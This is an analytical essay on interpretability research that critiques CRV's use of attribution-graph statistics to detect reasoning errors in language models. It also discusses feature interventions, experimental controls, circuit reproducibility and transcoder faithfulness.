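In the first case, CRV flagged the premature multiplication. Zhao and colleagues traced the warning to feature 91814, a highly active feature in the last layer that they associate with multiplication. They reran the solution up to the mistake and held that feature at zero. The model then added 7 to 14, multiplied the sum by 7 and gave the right answer, 147.

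The second case was the opposite of the first. The model correctly worked out 36 and then 41, but it treated the leading minus sign as a subtraction from -1. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the multiplication signal was too weak. They amplified a multiplication feature just before the faulty step, and the model multiplied -1 by 41 instead.

He and colleagues corrected a model's error in a binary search, which finds a number's place in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The faulty line set high to mid. If the list is [5] and the target is 3, then low, high and mid are all 0, so the line changes nothing and the program never stops. When they suppressed a middle-layer feature that they interpret as a "greedy matching" heuristic, the model wrote the correct line. They also report successes from amplifying features, but give no examples.

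### From the warning to the feature

A researcher has to use judgment to get from the warning to the feature. The maximum activation can show that some feature is very active, but not which one or what it represents. In the second case, no statistic could have shown that a multiplication feature in particular was too weak. The model multiplied too early in one written solution and failed to multiply in the other, so a researcher might have picked the same features from the text alone.

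The timing is also a problem. A last-layer feature can affect only the prediction at its own token, because no attention layer follows to carry its output to later tokens. If Zhao and colleagues drew this graph at their usual position, the end of the step, it recorded feature 91814 while the model was predicting what comes after 98. That was several tokens after the model had chosen to multiply. The feature may also have been active when the model made that choice, but the graph that CRV scored can't show whether it was.

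### What the corrections show

The first correction is evidence that feature 91814 influenced the choice of operation. It's weaker evidence that the feature explains the choice, because a last-layer feature acts directly on next-token scores. Suppressing it may have done little more than make the word "Multiply" less likely.

Suppose the model gave "Multiply" a probability of 50% and "Add" 40%, and the feature added 1 to the logit of "Multiply". Removing the feature divides the odds of "Multiply" against "Add" by *e* (about 2.7), from 1.25 to 0.46, so "Add" becomes more likely. But the real cause of the error could be whatever made the two probabilities so close, such as attention to the wrong bracket. The model solves most problems of this length, so the right operation may well have been almost as likely as the wrong one.

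A researcher could test this by lowering the score of "Multiply" directly, without a transcoder. If that corrected such errors just as often, the feature would add nothing to the explanation.

The model also multiplied 7 by 21 in the next step. If feature 91814 was still set to zero, the model doesn't need it to multiply. If Zhao and colleagues had stopped suppressing it by then, they had to know the right order of operations to decide when to suppress it.

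The objection about single words is weaker for the CodeCircuit feature, which is in a middle layer, because later layers can process its output. But the feature's label is uncertain, because "high = mid" is correct in another common version of binary search, which loops while low is less than high. The model may have mixed up the two versions. In that case, the feature could represent a valid algorithm, and suppressing it would break programs that use that algorithm correctly.

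### From one feature to density and centrality

Showing that one feature caused an error would not show that the graph's density or centrality caused it. In a graph with 2,000 nodes and a density of 0.25, deleting one node changes the density by at most about 0.00025, a tiny fraction of the variation between steps on GSM8K. When the deleted node is a last-layer feature, every other feature at that moment keeps its activation, because no later layer receives the change. In the multiplication case, the output therefore changed while the graph's structure stayed almost the same, which suggests, if anything, that the overall structure was not the cause.

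Density is also hard to test by experiment because a researcher can't change it without changing particular connections. Weakening connections from the problem statement could lower density by the same amount as weakening connections that compute a product, but the two changes would probably affect the answer differently. The claim that low density causes errors therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which connections change.

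A graph statistic could still be a reliable symptom of an error. If the model parsed the brackets incorrectly early on, that mistake might activate the multiplication feature and also change the graph's density. Suppressing the feature would then correct the answer without changing the density, and the classifier might still flag the step. Neither study reports the classifier's error score after the correction.

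### Controls for interventions

Three successes mean little without a count of the attempts. If suppressing an arbitrary feature had a 5% chance of correcting an error, a researcher who tried 20 features would succeed at least once 64% of the time. The table lists controls that would make the evidence much stronger.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Rerun the step without any change | The model sometimes gets it right anyway |
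| Suppress random features from the same layer | Any disturbance can dislodge the mistake |
| Lower the score of the wrong word directly | The feature only promotes that word |
| Suppress the feature during correct steps | The model needs the feature for valid work |
| Count successes on new errors | The feature was chosen to fit one case |

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) used random controls in experiments on rhyming. In the two strongest cases, intervening with a chosen feature raised the probability of a target word to 0.48 and 0.85. Replacing that feature with random features or random directions never raised the probability above 0.00007. The effect also depended heavily on which feature was chosen. In one model, swapping one plausible feature for another changed the effect from a 3.5-fold increase in probability to a 33,860-fold increase.

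Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a causal test on many cases in Llama 3.1 8B. When they removed the contributions of features that match a small group of arithmetic neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. This is much better evidence that a set of features matters than correcting a single sum. But breaking a skill is easier than repairing an error, because a repair requires the right change at the right moment.

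An intervention could spoil more correct steps than it fixes incorrect ones. About 120 in 10,000 of CRV's arithmetic steps are incorrect, so an intervention that fixed half of those errors and spoiled 1% of the correct steps would fix 60 and spoil 99. If researchers applied it only to the roughly 270 steps that CRV might flag at 50% recall, it would fix 30 and spoil 2. A classifier could therefore help researchers decide where to intervene, even if its statistics don't describe the cause of the error.

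### Graphs drawn before the step

Zhao and colleagues tested drawing each graph one step early, which helps separate signs that an error is likely from traces of the error itself. For the first step, they used the graph from the end of the question.

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the step | 68.66 | 85.95 | 70.32 |
| AUROC after the step | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |
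| AUPR before | 1.80 | 12.05 | 16.19 |
| AUPR after | 0.97 | 28.92 | 14.3 |
| FPR@95 before | 77.44 | 47.89 | 85.29 |
| FPR@95 after | 79.17 | 37.09 | 79.61 |

The later graph does better on all three measures for arithmetic but on only one of three for each of the other datasets, although Zhao and colleagues describe its advantage as clear and consistent.

On GSM8K, the finished step adds nothing to the AUROC. The classifier may be detecting text length, a mistake already under way, or hard problems. The test probably contained too few errors to rule out a small benefit from the later graph.

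Even on arithmetic, most of the signal is present before the model writes the step. The earlier graph has about 85% of the later graph's advantage over chance. It also beats the best baseline, Energy, by more than nine points, although Energy uses the finished step. The signal may reflect how hard the next calculation is, or a wrong plan the model has already formed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier state may contain signs of intent or planning.

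The extra 6.5 points on arithmetic could be a trace of the failed calculation. They could also come from differences in the text of the step, since the later graph depends on that text and wrong steps may contain larger numbers or different operations. Filtering the correct steps may have contributed too.

Two experiments would help to separate these explanations:

- **Sample the same step many times.** Suppose a model continues the same text 20 times and makes a mistake in some of the continuations. All 20 share one earlier graph, so a classifier using that graph has an AUROC of exactly 50% among them. If the later graphs distinguish the right steps from the wrong ones, they contain information that the difficulty of the problem can't supply.
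- **Insert errors that the model did not make.** A researcher could write 14 + 7 = 31 into an otherwise correct solution and draw the graph there. If the classifier flagged such errors as often as the model's own, it would be responding to the wrong text, or to the model's reaction to it, and not to a failed calculation.

### Different circuits with the same function

Two graphs can differ even when the model did the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and must predict D. The paper kept the task the same but varied how common the tokens were in the model's training data.

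The 75 circuits come from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each circuit is a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that is enough to perform the task. The extraction method starts with all connections and removes those that barely affect the output.

The circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger than those for common ones. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference "phantom specialization". When they trained small models to use two different rules, the same tests did detect a difference in function.

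If attribution graphs behave like the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, rare words or numbers could enlarge a graph without changing how the model reasons. A classifier could then predict errors from graph size only because models make more mistakes on unusual inputs. But those circuits describe whole components over many examples, while CRV's graphs describe features on one input. The study did not test circuits made of features, so the problem may be smaller or larger for them.

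### Reproducing a published circuit

Jacopin's rhyming experiments tested Anthropic's well-known 2025 report that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the next line. Anthropic's researchers changed the ending by suppressing those features and adding a feature for a different word, but this worked only when they intervened at the line break.

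Jacopin tried this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six sets of cross-layer transcoders. Across seven combinations, the intervention again worked at only one position, but that position was next to the rhyme word in nearly every case and never at the line break. The effect was large enough to change the generated text in only two combinations.

When the model had to write the whole line, adding the feature for "around" at the line break made "around" the first word in 703 of 720 lines from one model but did not affect the rhyme. Jacopin then avoided transcoders by copying in the model's entire internal state from the line break of a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin concludes that the experiments reproduced the original figure's "shape, not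 its mechanism".

This doesn't refute the original finding, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a much larger model and Jacopin used a different method to find features. Hanna and Ameisen found evidence of rhyme planning in open Qwen3 models, though it was weakest in the smallest ones. Lindsey and colleagues report that other groups have reproduced many of the findings from attribution graphs.

The experiments show how an intervention can succeed without revealing what the model normally does. At the position where Jacopin's intervention worked, the chosen features had been inactive in all seven combinations, so changing them pushed the model toward new words without altering anything it had been computing with those features. The same objection applies to CRV's amplification case, because boosting a multiplication feature may produce a multiplication even if its weakness did not cause the error.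 The suppression case is stronger on this point because the feature was already active.

### Whether transcoders copy the mechanism

An attribution graph describes the model's computation only as well as the transcoders do. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example in which a transcoder gives the right output by the wrong route. The original network computes the absolute value of each input from two simple parts:

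$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Normally the transcoder learns these parts. Olah then took one input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, and repeated it often during training. The transcoder learned a single feature for that input, because one feature is sparser than three. The original network processes this input like any other.

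A graph of that input would have one feature node where a faithful graph would have three. CRV's transcoders were trained on web text, where common sums appear many times. If some of these sums have their own features, the graphs for those sums could be smaller even though the model computes them like other sums. Olah calls the results preliminary and notes that a transcoder can diverge from the model only to a limited extent, because it has to match the model after every layer.

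Real transcoders also show signs of this problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small changes in the input affect the output of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B and the output of its transcoder. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was about 0.3. Features that correspond to single neurons accounted for nearly all of it, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. Olah argues that even a good transcoder shouldn't match perfectly, because some neurons represent several features at once.

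The type of transcoder can also change the apparent number of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a small network with a known two-step calculation. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's output perfectly but represented the calculation as one step. The researchers' post on this work reports that per-layer transcoders, the kind CRV uses, recovered both steps.

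The post also compares per-layer and cross-layer graphs of Gemma-2-2B completing a standard software license. The per-layer graph suggests that the model relies on general grammar with some memorization, while the cross-layer graph suggests almost pure memorization. The model's real mechanism is unknown, so we can't tell which graph is right. But statistics such as path length would differ between the two graphs even though the model and the text are the same.

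### What graphs offer that length does not

The best argument for the graph approach is that it identifies parts of the model that researchers can test. A token count might predict errors on GSM8K as well as CRV does, but it doesn't show which part of the model to change. A researcher could test the claim that feature 91814 causes premature multiplication by suppressing the feature in hundreds of similar errors and measuring how often the model recovers.

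Such tests can also reveal mistakes in the graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that when researchers change a transcoder feature and observe the original model's output, the result is partly independent of the transcoder. If the transcoder misrepresents the model, the predicted effects will tend not to appear.

This safeguard requires the intervention to act on the original model. Zhao and colleagues write that they analyzed a version with transcoders in place of the MLPs. Error corrections can make such a version match the original exactly, but only for one input, and the input changes with every new token. Without the corrections, small differences can add up. Mao and colleagues found that the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. If disagreements were independent, the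 two would agree throughout a 100-token solution only 27% of the time. Subtracting the feature's contribution from the original model would avoid this problem.

The argument supports attribution graphs more than the statistics computed from them. A researcher can trace the graph of any wrong step, including one found with a calculator, but the 55 statistics omit the identities of the features, which are what make the tracing useful. A classifier that received those identities could learn, for example, that a multiplication feature is active where the expression calls for addition. Its warnings would then identify a feature that a researcher could suppress.
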